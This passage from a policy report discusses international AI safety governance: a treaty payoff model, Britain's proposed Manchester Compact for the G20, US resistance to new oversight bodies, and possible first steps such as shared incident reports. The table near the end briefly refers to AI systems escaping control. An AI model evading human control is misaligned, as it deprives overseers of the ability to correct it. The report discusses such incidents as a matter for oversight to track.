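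Other states could also change the payoffs, for example by denying new chips to states that refuse. If losing access lowered A's payoff by more than 5 points, A would accept even at low danger. It would be hard to cut off the United States this way, because its companies design most of the leading chips. The United States has also bypassed the Seabed Authority, so it might ignore an AI licensing body.

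The numbers are invented, and real governments can't calculate such odds. The United States and China may also disagree about the danger, in which case the more worried one would want a treaty that the other had no reason to sign.

### The Manchester Compact and the G20

The proposals now under discussion would leave every government free to refuse. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, for 2027. Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would rest on four principles:

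- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the AI companies and described the principles as the start of a conversation. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that other governments have not yet agreed to the plan. None of the four principles includes a veto. An expert working at Tarn could discover and report that managers had ignored a failed hacking test, and Tarn could still release the model the next day unless its own government intervened.

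According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain's negotiating position has a weakness because it wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. It would be asking other countries to accept independent checks while its own AISI still depends on the cooperation of companies, including Google DeepMind in London.

The bigger obstacle is the United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026. Before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The ministers agreed on a statement covering six subjects, including pro-innovation policy, skills, intellectual property and technical standards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's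 *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They also adopted the Carolina Principles, which call for investment in research and wider use of trusted technology.

The G20 can't compel its members to do anything, and it works by consensus, so the United States alone can keep an oversight body out of a joint statement. American policy may not be fully settled, however. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes divisions within the administration. Even China's president, Xi Jinping, takes a different position from Trump, who wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

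As of 5 December 2026, G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the summit. In July, Patrick reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for talks between Trump and Xi (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). Those talks could matter more for licensing than the joint statement, since the two countries already have a narrow deal on AI incidents.

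The smaller steps could still affect the beliefs that matter in the game above.

| Step | Who has proposed it | What it could show governments |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Britain | How often AI systems escape control, and how serious the results are |
| Common tests | Altman, Amodei | Whether new models are becoming more dangerous |
| Independent checks on developers | Britain, the 21 countries | Whether companies keep their promises |
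| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | Whether rivals can agree on a rule and verify it |

Incident reports are probably the most useful place to start, because they bear directly on the disagreement about danger and reveal fewer secrets than a safety case. They could also show that the danger is smaller than Bengio fears, which would weaken the case for a veto. Britain has until the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026) to get even these steps agreed.
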